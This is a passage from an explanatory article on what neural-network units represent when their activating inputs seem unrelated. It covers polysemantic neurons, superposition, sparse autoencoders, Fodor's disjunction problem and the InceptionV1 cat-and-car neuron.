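# What an internal unit of a neural network represents when the inputs that activate it have nothing evident in common

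## The question, and why a list of activating inputs does not answer it

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are right often enough. No engineer decides what the intermediate numbers should represent. The field of interpretability tries to work this out afterwards. In its most common procedure, a researcher picks one internal quantity, runs a large collection of inputs through the network, ranks them by the value they produce, and looks for something the top inputs have in common. If they all show dog snouts, the researcher labels the quantity "dog snout".

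Sometimes the inputs on the list have nothing evident in common. The best-known case is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, a word Anthropic (2023) used for neurons that "respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs". Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, uses it more broadly, for a neuron that appears to have several unrelated jobs or that looks impossible to understand. With "seemingly" and "appears", both definitions describe how the neuron looks to an observer as well as the neuron itself. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, explicitly note that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity. Calling a neuron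 polysemantic therefore leaves open what it represents, if it represents anything.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in a set of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In the simplest common version the function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

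The result, a, is the neuron's activation. This simple arithmetic can compute logical functions. Benson (2026), in *Embedding boolean circuits in a neural network*, uses inputs that are 0 or 1 and treats the neuron as "on" when its sum exceeds zero. A + B − 0.5 then computes "A or B", and A + B − 1.5 computes "A and B". The two differ only in their bias.

A neuron also has an output. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, neurons read from and add to the residual stream, a long list of numbers passed from layer to layer. Each neuron has one fixed output vector, a list of numbers as long as the stream. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. The input determines only how much of the vector the neuron adds.

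Researchers interpret directions in activation space as well as single neurons. The activations at one layer together fix a point in this space, which has one dimension for each activation. A direction is an arrow from the origin, and one measures how far the point lies along it by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. For activations (0.5, 0.2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), this gives 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46. A single neuron's activation is the special case where the arrow lies along one axis. The concepts a network computes with need not line up with those axes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this point back to Paul Smolensky's work of 1986. Researchers therefore study other directions too, and use sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from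 the activations of the first. Here *unit* means any of these, or any other internal quantity whose value a researcher can read off and try to interpret. The inputs that activate a unit of any kind may have nothing evident in common.

Current language models add a complication that affects how one should draw up the list in the first place. The neuron in the equation above can never have a negative activation. Many frontier models, however, use a gated design, SwiGLU, which Yeh (2026), in *SwiGLU*, describes as a standard choice. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out how it works. The neuron has two sets of input weights and so takes two readings of the residual stream, a gate reading g and a linear reading u. Its activation is

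a = Swish(g) × u

where Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, pushes large negative ones almost to zero, and dips slightly below zero in between. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. With g = 3 and u = −2 it is about −5.7, and the neuron now subtracts its output vector where before it added it. With g = −3 the gate is nearly shut, and the activation stays small whatever the sign of u. There is also a back door to a positive value: if g is weakly negative and u is negative too, the two minus signs cancel, so that g = −1 and u = −2 give about 0.5.

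A gated neuron can thus do two different things, one for each sign of its activation. Researchers call each sign a pole (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*), and many now interpret the two poles separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so only when its activation is negative, by subtracting its vector. Anyone who sorted inputs from the highest activation down would miss these cases, and anyone who sorted by size regardless of sign could mix two unrelated lists. Some incoherent lists come from this kind of sorting, but in the hard cases even the list for a single pole is mixed.

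### Vehicle and content

Researchers usually put the question in terms of "features", but they use the word both for parts of a network and for properties of its inputs. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two influential papers. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "neural networks consist of meaningful, understandable features", which puts features inside the network. They also wrote that the cat-and-car neuron responds to the eyes and whiskers of a cat and the shiny fronts of cars, "not some subtle shared feature", which puts features in the images. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for what a neuron responds to, but also for directions in activation space. Both uses have continued, with Anthropic (2025) describing features as parts of the network, "interpretable building blocks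 that the model uses in its computations".

Philosophers of mind call the two senses vehicle and content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define the vehicle as the internal symbol, signal or aspect of activity whose function is to encode something. The content is the external condition the vehicle represents, which may be an object, a property, a category, a relation or a whole proposition. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the coastline is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a neuron's activation and the content might be *cat*.

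This distinction matters when the list of activating inputs is mixed. Suppose a researcher announces that a network has "a cat-or-car feature". In the vehicle sense, this means that some unit is active for cats and for cars, which can be checked by running images through the network. In the content sense, it means that the network represents the property of being a cat or a car, which is the claim in dispute. Using one word for both makes it easy to mistake evidence for the first claim for evidence for the second. It is safer to call the internal quantity a unit and what it may stand for a property, and to use "feature" only when quoting others.

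The distinction between vehicle and content also separates two kinds of disagreement. People may disagree about what the unit represents, or about whether the unit is the right vehicle in the first place. If it is the wrong vehicle, it has no content of its own, just as the left half of a letter stands for nothing by itself.

Finally, a unit may have no content at all. Machine-learning researchers often call any internal pattern of activity a representation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the term for internal entities that stand for something else, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two. Philosophers commonly require that a representation also play a role in the system. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) requires a state both to track some aspect of the world and to play the right kind of part in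 the system's processing, so a unit whose activity tracked the presence of cats could still represent nothing.

### A unit with nothing hidden

Real units are messy, and it is easy to suspect that any puzzle about them would go away with better measurements. A made-up unit removes that suspicion. Suppose that earlier layers of an image classifier produce two scores, one that is near 1 for clear pictures of cats and one that is near 1 for pictures of car fronts, and that a later neuron combines them:

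a = max(0, cat + 0.9 car − 0.5)

A clear cat gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A car front gives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A cat sitting on the bonnet of a car gives 1.4. The earlier layers give a fox in dim light a cat score of 0.6, so the result is 0.1. A dog in daylight has a cat score of 0.3, so the result is below zero and the neuron stays off.

The equation completely describes how inputs drive this unit. People can still disagree about what the unit represents, and at least four answers have some merit.

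One interpretation is that the unit represents cats and its response to cars is noise. The cat score has the larger weight, and a clear cat produces more activation than a car front does. But a half-hidden cat with a score of 0.7 produces an activation of only 0.2, half of what a car front produces. Anyone who dismisses the response to cars as noise because it is weaker than the response to a clear cat has to explain why the response to a half-hidden cat is not noise too.

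Another possibility is that the unit represents cats or cars. The formula is very nearly Benson's OR gate, with slightly unequal weights. But an on-or-off OR gate gives the same output for one true input as for two, whereas this unit activates far more strongly for the cat on the bonnet than for the other inputs. A later neuron that subtracted 1 from the activation before applying its own cut-off would respond only to cats and cars together, so for that neuron the unit would serve as an AND gate.

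The unit may instead represent something cats and cars have in common. Cat faces and car fronts both have two bright, round shapes placed symmetrically, and the cat and car scores may both depend on an earlier measure of that pattern. The equation neither shows this nor rules it out. Its terms are named "cat" and "car" only because whoever wrote it chose those names. In a trained network, the equation would be x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.5, and a researcher would first have to interpret x₁ and x₂, using methods open to the same doubts.

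The last answer is that the unit represents nothing. The equation leaves out what later layers do with a. If they don't use it, the unit is a number that happens to rise when cats or cars appear, and on the stricter philosophical usage it has no content.

A list of activating inputs depends on the threshold chosen to make it, so it does not even give these four parties a fixed body of evidence. Above 0, the activating set contains cats, car fronts and the fox. Above 0.3, the fox and the half-hidden cat drop out. Above 0.45, the plain car fronts drop out too, leaving clear cats, some with cars and some without. Above 1, only cats on cars are left. A researcher who looked at the top twenty images in a collection with plenty of cats on cars would confidently write "cat on a car".

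### Properties that fit every test equally well

Testing more inputs often helps. If a researcher thinks the unit represents two bright round shapes on either side of a center, they can try an owl's face or a pair of wall lamps. If the unit doesn't activate, that is evidence against the proposal.

However, testing can separate two proposals only if someone tries an input on which they differ. Two properties are coextensive when they are true of exactly the same things. The textbook example is having a heart and having kidneys, which are different properties, though it is usually said that every animal with one has the other. Properties can also be coextensive only on the inputs a researcher has tested, and then the results give no reason to prefer one over the other.

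We can count how many answers the tests leave open. Let N be the number of possible inputs and n the number tested. Each untested input could fall inside or outside the set that the unit stands for, so 2^(N − n) different sets agree with every test. One more test halves that number, but for a colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels, N is about 10 to the power 29,592, so any feasible number of tests still leaves an enormous number of sets. Nearly all of these sets are gerrymandered, meaning that their members share no property simpler than a list of the cases, and researchers ignore them in favour of simpler candidates. That preference is reasonable, but it comes from the researcher and not from the results. It also helps least when the activating inputs have nothing evident in common. For the unit above, "cat" is simpler than "cat or car" but fits the inputs worse, and someone has to decide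 how much fit to give up for a simpler description.

Even if a description matched the unit's behavior on every possible image, that would not be enough to make it the unit's content. For example, "input for which cat + 0.9 car exceeds 0.5" picks out exactly the images that turn the unit on, but only because it restates the unit's equation. Every unit in every network has a description of this kind, including units with no role at all.

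Nor is it clearly necessary. Williams and colleagues ask what makes an internal state represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. If a unit activates when the network is shown a picture of a stuffed toy cat, that doesn't settle whether the unit represents cats or cat-shaped things. One person could conclude that it represents cat-shaped things, and another that it represents cats and activated by mistake. Both would agree that the unit activated and that the picture shows a toy, so their disagreement is about whether the activation was a mistake.

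### Fodor's disjunction problem

Philosophers have worked on this disagreement for four decades, usually under the name "the disjunction problem." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. The problem challenges the simple and attractive theory that an internal state represents whatever causes it. On this theory, a state in someone's head is about dogs because dogs cause it.

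Now a fox in poor light causes the same state. Intuitively, the person has mistaken the fox for a dog. That requires the state to mean *dog*, so that it is false when a fox causes it. But according to the theory, a state means whatever causes it, and foxes in poor light are among the causes. The state therefore means *dog or fox in poor light*, and on this occasion it is true. The same reasoning adds any other cause, such as a wolf, a stuffed dog or a blow to the head, to what the state means, so the state can never be wrong.

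The problem arises twice for the cat-or-car unit. The fox in dim light activates it at 0.1, which could be an error or could mean that the unit's content also includes such foxes. The car front activates it at 0.4 and raises the same question, since someone who holds that the unit represents cats will count every car front as an error too. The table compares three possible contents against the same activations and marks whether the unit is correctly on or off for each input.

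| Input | Activation | Content: cat | Content: cat or car | Content: cat, car or dimly lit fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.5 | right | right | right |
| Half-hidden cat | 0.2 | right | right | right |
| Cat on a car bonnet | 1.4 | right | right | right |
| Car front | 0.4 | wrong | right | right |
| Fox in dim light | 0.1 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Dog in daylight | 0 | right | right | right |

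The list of inputs provides only the activation column, which is the same under all three contents. The last content has a perfect record, but this does not support it, because we can give any unit a perfect record by adding its failures to the description.

Counting only activations under good conditions might exclude the fox, but it would not settle what the unit represents. Good conditions could mean proper lighting and an unobstructed view or, for a network, a clean image and an activation well above zero. Fodor's objection, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if only dogs cause the state in good light, the state could mean *dog* or equally *dog in good light*. Requiring good light also would not exclude the car front, which activates the unit even then.

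A causal theory must also specify which link in the chain of causes a state represents. When someone sees a dog, the reflected light and the image on the retina cause the resulting mental state as surely as the dog does. An image classifier receives only arrays of pixel values, so a unit that responds to pictures of cats could represent either cats or the sort of pixel pattern that cats produce. Researchers can also set a unit's activation by hand, much as microelectrodes set off a brain state in the encyclopedia's example. No one wants to count the researcher's intervention as part of what the unit represents, but a purely causal theory has to give a reason for excluding it.

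Landau and Keren apply the problem to machine learning and conclude that covariance between an internal state and the world cannot determine what the state represents. A list of activating inputs records this covariance. If a unit's activations can never be errors, its content is the set of inputs that activate it, including the fox, and "represents" means only "is active for". If some activations can be errors, something other than the list has to determine which ones are.

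There are six main answers to what a unit like this one represents, and they differ on whether it can represent anything and, if so, what.

1. The unit mixes several properties, because the network has more of them to store than it has neurons, and one should separate the mixture and interpret its parts.
2. The inputs do share a property, which observers have missed.
3. The unit represents a disjunction, *cat or car*, and a correct description lists the parts.
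4. The unit represents whatever the later layers of the network use it for.
5. The unit represents what training selected it to detect, and any other input that turns it on is an error.
6. There is no fact about what the unit represents beyond the description that best serves a given purpose.

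## First view: the unit mixes several properties and is the wrong thing to interpret

According to the most influential of the six answers, a neuron that activates for cats and for cars represents neither. The network represents *cat* with one pattern across many neurons and *car* with another, and this neuron happens to be only part of each pattern.

Researchers call this kind of sharing superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its standard form. Inputs can have far more useful properties than a layer has neurons, but any one input has only a few of them. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each property its own direction, with a little overlap between directions. If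 it does so for more properties than the layer has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one property.

### Why overlap can be cheap

To see whether training produces such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one property. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

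x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of biases. Column i of W is the direction that stores property i. The dot product of two columns, Wᵢ · Wⱼ, measures how much property j leaks into the output for property i, which the paper calls interference. Training adjusts W and b to make the output match the input, weighting the squared error on each property by an importance Iᵢ. Each property is absent with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

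The smallest case has two properties and one dimension. The network could store only the first property, or it could store both in opposite directions. In the second case, W = [1, −1] and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first property is present, at strength 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. Errors arise only when both properties are present.

Overlap reduces the average loss when properties are rare but increases it when they are common. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a property is present, and let both properties have importance 1. Dropping the second property and always outputting zero for it gives an average loss of p/3. Storing both gives p²/3, because errors occur only when both are present. With p = 0.1, the losses are 0.033 and 0.0033. Outputting the dropped property's average instead of zero lowers the first loss only to 0.031. When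 both properties are always present, dropping one and outputting its average gives a loss of 0.083, while storing both gives 0.333.

ReLU is essential to this. In a version of the model without it, Elhage and colleagues show that the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network stores more properties, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Because the second sum squares the leakage, negative leakage adds as much to it as positive leakage does, and storing more properties than dimensions never reduces the total. With ReLU and only one property present, negative leakage adds no error, because ReLU sets it to zero. A negative bias can also remove small positive leakage.

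The trained networks behaved accordingly. When trained on dense data, a network with two dimensions for five properties of varying importance stored the two most important at right angles and left out the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Larger networks, with 20 properties in 5 dimensions and 80 in 20, showed the same progression, and the less important properties were the first to share dimensions.

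Which properties share space also depends on how often they occur together. In further experiments, the networks tended to assign opposite directions to properties that never occurred together. They gave properties that always occurred together perpendicular directions where there was room, and sometimes merged them where there was not. Properties that rarely appear in the same input are the easiest to store together, and they often have little in common, which helps to explain why the lists of activating inputs are so strange.

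### Five properties in a plane

The pentagon shows how a neuron can respond to an arbitrary-looking mix of properties even though each property has its own direction. Suppose the five properties are cat faces, car fronts, violins, snow and handwriting, in that order around the pentagon, with directions 72 degrees apart. When a property is at full strength, its value along any direction is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the property's own. A neuron that lies along the cat direction therefore responds 1.00 to cats, 0.31 to car fronts and handwriting, and −0.81 to violins and snow. Only cats, car fronts and handwriting activate it above zero.

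Raising the threshold above 0.31 would solve the problem for this neuron, but a neuron need not lie along the direction of a property. The table also gives values for two neurons, A and B, at right angles to each other, with A halfway between the cat and car directions. Their values can be negative, as in the toy model's hidden layer.

| Property | Along the cat direction | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
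| Cat face | 1.00 | 0.81 | −0.59 |
| Car front | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Violin | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.95 |
| Snow | −0.81 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Handwriting | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron A responds equally to cats and cars and positively to nothing else, so no threshold on A separates them. But neuron B responds differently to cats and cars, so the network can still distinguish them. A later neuron that computes 0.81A − 0.59B recovers the cat column, and a bias of −0.31 removes the response to cars and handwriting. In this network, "cat or car" accurately describes when A is positive, but the later neuron uses A together with B to detect only cats.

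The arrangement fails when several properties occur at once. A delivery van with handwriting on its bonnet gives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 along the cat direction, which leaves 0.31 after the bias, so the later neuron responds as if a cat were present. On the superposition view, this is an error caused by interference. But it is an error only if the direction represents *cat* rather than *cat, or car with handwriting*, so the disjunction problem now arises for directions. In the toy model we can tell which of these the direction represents, because the experimenter wrote the list of properties and trained the network to reproduce them, but nobody has such a list for a real network.

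### What would count as one property

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" that might supply the list, and we can test each on "cat or car".

If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat or car" is a feature. The paper argues against this definition because cat and car seem to be features, while "cat+car" and "cat−car" seem to be mixtures of them. Many people share this intuition, but the dispute is over whether it is correct.

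A feature could instead be defined as any property that people can understand. This doesn't exclude "cat or car" either, because people understand it. The definition could require a single concept, but it would then have to specify what makes a concept single. Requiring that people understand the property also rules out too much. Elhage and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might discover a chemical structure that nobody yet understands, and they want such a structure to count as a feature.

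"Toy Models of Superposition" prefers to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though it calls this definition slightly circular and does not hold to it firmly. Under this definition, whether something is a feature depends on what larger networks do. If larger image classifiers reliably have one neuron for cats and another for cars, and none for both, then "cat or car" is not a feature.

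However, this verdict would depend on what the networks learn to do. A network trained to sound an alarm whenever a cat or a car is in the driveway might have a "cat or car" neuron however large it was. The definition also sets no upper limit on size, and a very large classifier might have neurons for tabbies and Siamese cats but none for cats in general, so the definition may exclude "cat" as well as "cat or car". Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe this possibility for text in capital letters. A small language model might have one neuron for all such text, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in computer code and for shouting on the internet. By the standard of the larger network, the smaller network's "capitals" neuron is a mixture.

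### Superposition in language models

Elhage and colleagues noted that results from toy models leave open whether ordinary networks do the same. Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in seven Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations, and limited each probe to a few neurons to find the ones that mattered for the prediction.

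Their best example is compound words. "Social security" means something different from "social" and "security" apart, so a language model needs some way to represent the pair. For each of 21 such compounds, the team looked for neurons that activated on the pair but not on other pairs containing one of the words. Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model activated on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

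Several of these neurons together isolated a phrase much better than one did. The researchers found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security", although each also responded to many other phrases, some of them more strongly. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost completely from every other phrase they observed. For example, suppose each neuron's activation is 2 for "social security" and as high as 4 for some other phrase. No threshold on one neuron can then isolate "social security". But if no other phrase activates more than one of the three neurons, the activations add up to 6 for "social security" and at most 4 for anything else.

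Phrases suit this scheme because only one phrase of a given length can end at a given word, so two of them never interfere at the same position. Gurnee and colleagues also worked out that the scheme would need large input weights and strongly negative biases, and they found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the models' layers. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed to respond to a single property, such as one that was active on French text. Superposition may therefore explain some neurons in a model but not others.

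The compound-word result is good evidence that a neuron can have a mixed list because it is part of a shared code. It is weaker evidence that the layer stores more properties than it has neurons, since the team tested 21 compounds and did not count everything the layer represents. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a group of specialized neurons can be mistaken for superposition. If a probe detects athletes well with several neurons and badly with one, the cause could be superposition, or separate neurons could be detecting footballers, swimmers and so on. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish these cases, since a footballer would activate several neurons in a shared code but only one of the specialized neurons. The check doesn't work for a property like *living female soccer player*, which a network could represent with three separate neurons that are all active at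 once.

### Separating the mixture

If a neuron is the wrong vehicle, researchers need a way to find the right ones. In 2023 the leading proposal was the sparse autoencoder. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to a small transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The autoencoder takes the layer's activations x and computes a value for each latent i in its dictionary:

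fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

It then tries to rebuild x by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its value:

x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions, and the second penalizes the total activity of the latents. The researchers choose λ, which sets the balance between the two.

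The second term separates the mixed properties. In the plane above, a cat face is the point (0.81, −0.59) on the axes of neurons A and B. A dictionary with one latent for each pole of each neuron would need a total activity of 0.81 + 0.59 = 1.40 to describe it, while a dictionary that contains the cat direction needs only 1.00. Over many inputs, the dictionary with the lowest total activity tends to contain directions that can each account for a common input alone. The autoencoder is given no labels such as "cat" or "car" and relies instead on the assumption that the underlying properties are sparse.

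Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. One of its latents responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) in the training text were in Arabic script, but these made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was highly active. No neuron responded as specifically to Arabic script. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron whose activity most resembled the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, as one would expect if properties that seldom occur together share neurons.

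Two further tests suggested that the latent was more than a summary of the text. When the researchers removed its contribution, the model predicted Arabic characters less well, although the autoencoder's training had never used the model's predictions. A dictionary trained on a second transformer, which differed only in its random starting weights, contained a latent whose activity correlated with the original latent's at 0.91. Bricken and colleagues admitted that they picked their detailed examples because they were easy to analyze. They took no position on whether networks are really composed of such features or the features are a convenient description after the fact.

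### Latents with odd activating sets

These results made it reasonable at the time to hope that each latent would represent a single property, as neurons seemed not to. But the inputs that activate a latent can also seem unrelated. Even for the Arabic latent, only 25% of the tokens that barely activated it were Arabic.

One difficulty is that a dictionary's contents depend on its size, which the researcher chooses. When Bricken and colleagues trained larger dictionaries, a latent from a smaller one often split into several narrower latents. If a small dictionary has one latent for cats and a larger one has separate latents for tabbies and Siamese cats, we can't tell from the activations alone which dictionary lists the properties that the network represents. The phrase "sufficiently large network" raised the same problem about the size of the network.

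In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied latents that seemed to track the first letter of a word and found unexpected gaps. A latent that was active on most words starting with S would be inactive on a few, such as "short". A latent specific to "short" was active instead, and its direction included the missing first-letter information.

The training objective encourages such gaps because it penalizes total activity. If "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular directions of length 1, describing the word with two separate latents takes a total activity of 2, while a single latent that points halfway between the two directions takes only √2, about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore uses less activity if the "short" latent absorbs the first letter and the S latent stays off. The S latent then activates on words that start with S, except *short*. That exception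 comes from the autoencoder, not from the language model. The Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues similarly sometimes failed to activate on the prefix "al-", where another latent specific to Arabic script was active instead.

The dictionary can also depend on the random seed used to start its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in the seed shared just 30% of their latents. Autoencoders with the activity penalty given above were more stable than a popular alternative that keeps only a fixed number of latents active. An unstable latent could still correspond to a real property if the network uses a very large number of properties and each run finds different ones. Even so, a latent's appearance in only one run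 is, alone, poor evidence that the network uses the property.

Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether latents are the smallest parts. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, and a latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some added new information, so the smaller dictionaries had been incomplete. *Einstein* can still be a real property even though it has parts, but the results undermine the hope that an autoencoder will reach a level of description at which the splitting naturally stops.

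Latents also capture only part of what a network represents. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaced one layer's activations, the language model typically predicted text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is old and applies to the autoencoders of the time.

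These problems also affect attempts to measure superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder's activations to estimate how many "virtual neurons" a network simulates. This makes a loose idea measurable, but the estimate describes the network only as well as the autoencoder does.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the view that neurons are polysemantic and that networks use superposition to increase their capacity. They argue that even with a perfect dictionary, two latents that are never active together can appear to have a strong connection that does nothing useful. In their account, this happens because latents have to communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all apart. If so, a researcher who has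 found the right thing to interpret could still be misled by the weights about what it represents.

### Mixed lists without superposition

Superposition implies that some neurons have mixed lists, but they can also have other causes, the simplest of which is a rotation. If a layer has two neurons and represents two properties along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both properties, with magnitude 0.71. Rotating the axes would separate the properties completely. Anthropic treats this as a trivial kind of distributed representation, since it doesn't change the underlying geometry. The neuron is still the wrong thing to interpret, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each property its own.

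Bricken and colleagues themselves raise a more troubling alternative, that training could favour a neuron that responds to several kinds of context over one that responds to a single kind. In their example, a language model has one neuron that is either on or off. There are four equally common kinds of context, A, B, C and D, and each is always followed by its own distinctive word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three. Its average training loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

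Nothing in this model preserves the difference between A and B, so no dictionary could find it, whereas in the pentagon neuron B preserved the difference between cats and cars and a later neuron could recover it. The neuron here is therefore not a fragment of two cleaner vehicles, because those vehicles don't exist. Bricken and colleagues offered the example to explain why many neurons still responded to several things after they had removed superposition by forcing networks to use very few neurons at a time.

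For a real cat-and-car neuron, one should therefore check more than whether the list of inputs that activate it is mixed. One should also check whether other neurons in the layer separate cats from cars, and then whether later neurons combine those neurons with this one to do so. The second check matters because a network could tell cats from cars without using this neuron. Cammarata disputes that InceptionV1 passes this second check, and attributes most of the network's mixed neurons to its architecture.

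The superposition view also assumes that properties correspond to directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a reason for caution. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the model's activations. Two vectors that each steered toward one task could also, when summed, steer toward an unrelated third. If strength alone can change what a direction does, the directions a neuron is separated into may not each represent a single property. However, Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the experiment shows that a model can use directions this way, but not how often it does so with its own activations.

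In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) makes a more specific objection. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained model that is near its full capacity, but not in the MLP neurons, which are the ordinary neurons of a transformer. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. Linsefors also cites VPD, a method from the company Goodfire that breaks a network's weights into parts. VPD found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

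Toy models give the argument about noise some support. One model appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, and to do so better than a network that handled only 50 of the functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the improvement to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and the improvement vanished when the researchers removed the mixing. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks could compute absolute values in superposition, so such computation is possible, but Linsefors claims that it usually isn't worth the noise.

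In the toy model, an active neuron raises the output for every property it helps to store, and other neurons cancel the excess. But Shone and Dunlap recently found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This also fits poorly with heavy superposition among the neurons, though that conclusion depends on their method being able to recognize the second concept. The count from VPD needs similar care, because it is the number of parts that one method found, just as 131,072 was the number of latents that Bricken and colleagues decided to allow.

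The compound-word neurons remain the best evidence on the other side, and they come from the early layers of models released in 2023. Both findings could be true if a few early layers share neurons among phrases and most other layers do not. Linsefors's position also allows some mixing. A neuron that reads the cat direction from a crowded residual stream also picks up a little of any nearby direction, as in the 0.31 for cars and handwriting. That would explain weak, stray activations at the bottom of a list, but not a neuron that responds as strongly to cars as to cats.

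## Second view: the inputs share a property that observers have missed

Pictures of cats and pictures of cars might activate the same neuron because they have something in common that nobody has noticed. The neuron would then represent that single property, even though researchers describe it as responding to two unrelated things.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier case of this, a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that initially confused the researchers. Each neuron responds when one side of its patch of the image has fine detail and the other side has only smooth, gradual changes. A bird on a branch and a coffee cup on a table might both produce this contrast, but a list of the objects in the pictures would not reveal it. The contrast often marks the edge of an object, especially when the background is out of focus, so detecting it can help a network classify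 images. The researchers had not expected such a property, but they found the neurons simple and elegant once they understood it.

In the same paper, they firmly denied that the cat-and-car neuron was another such case, though one of them has since changed his mind.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The neuron is unit 55 in the mixed4e layer of InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* (2017) presented it as an example of a neuron that represents a strange mixture of ideas, in this case cats, foxes and cars.

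The evidence came mainly from the technique the article is named after. A researcher starts with an image of random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats. The resulting picture should show what causes the neuron to activate, whereas a photograph also contains things that only accompany the cause. One run usually produces only one kind of picture, so the researchers generated several at once and added a penalty for similarity between them. For unit 55, some of the pictures showed animal faces and others showed cars.

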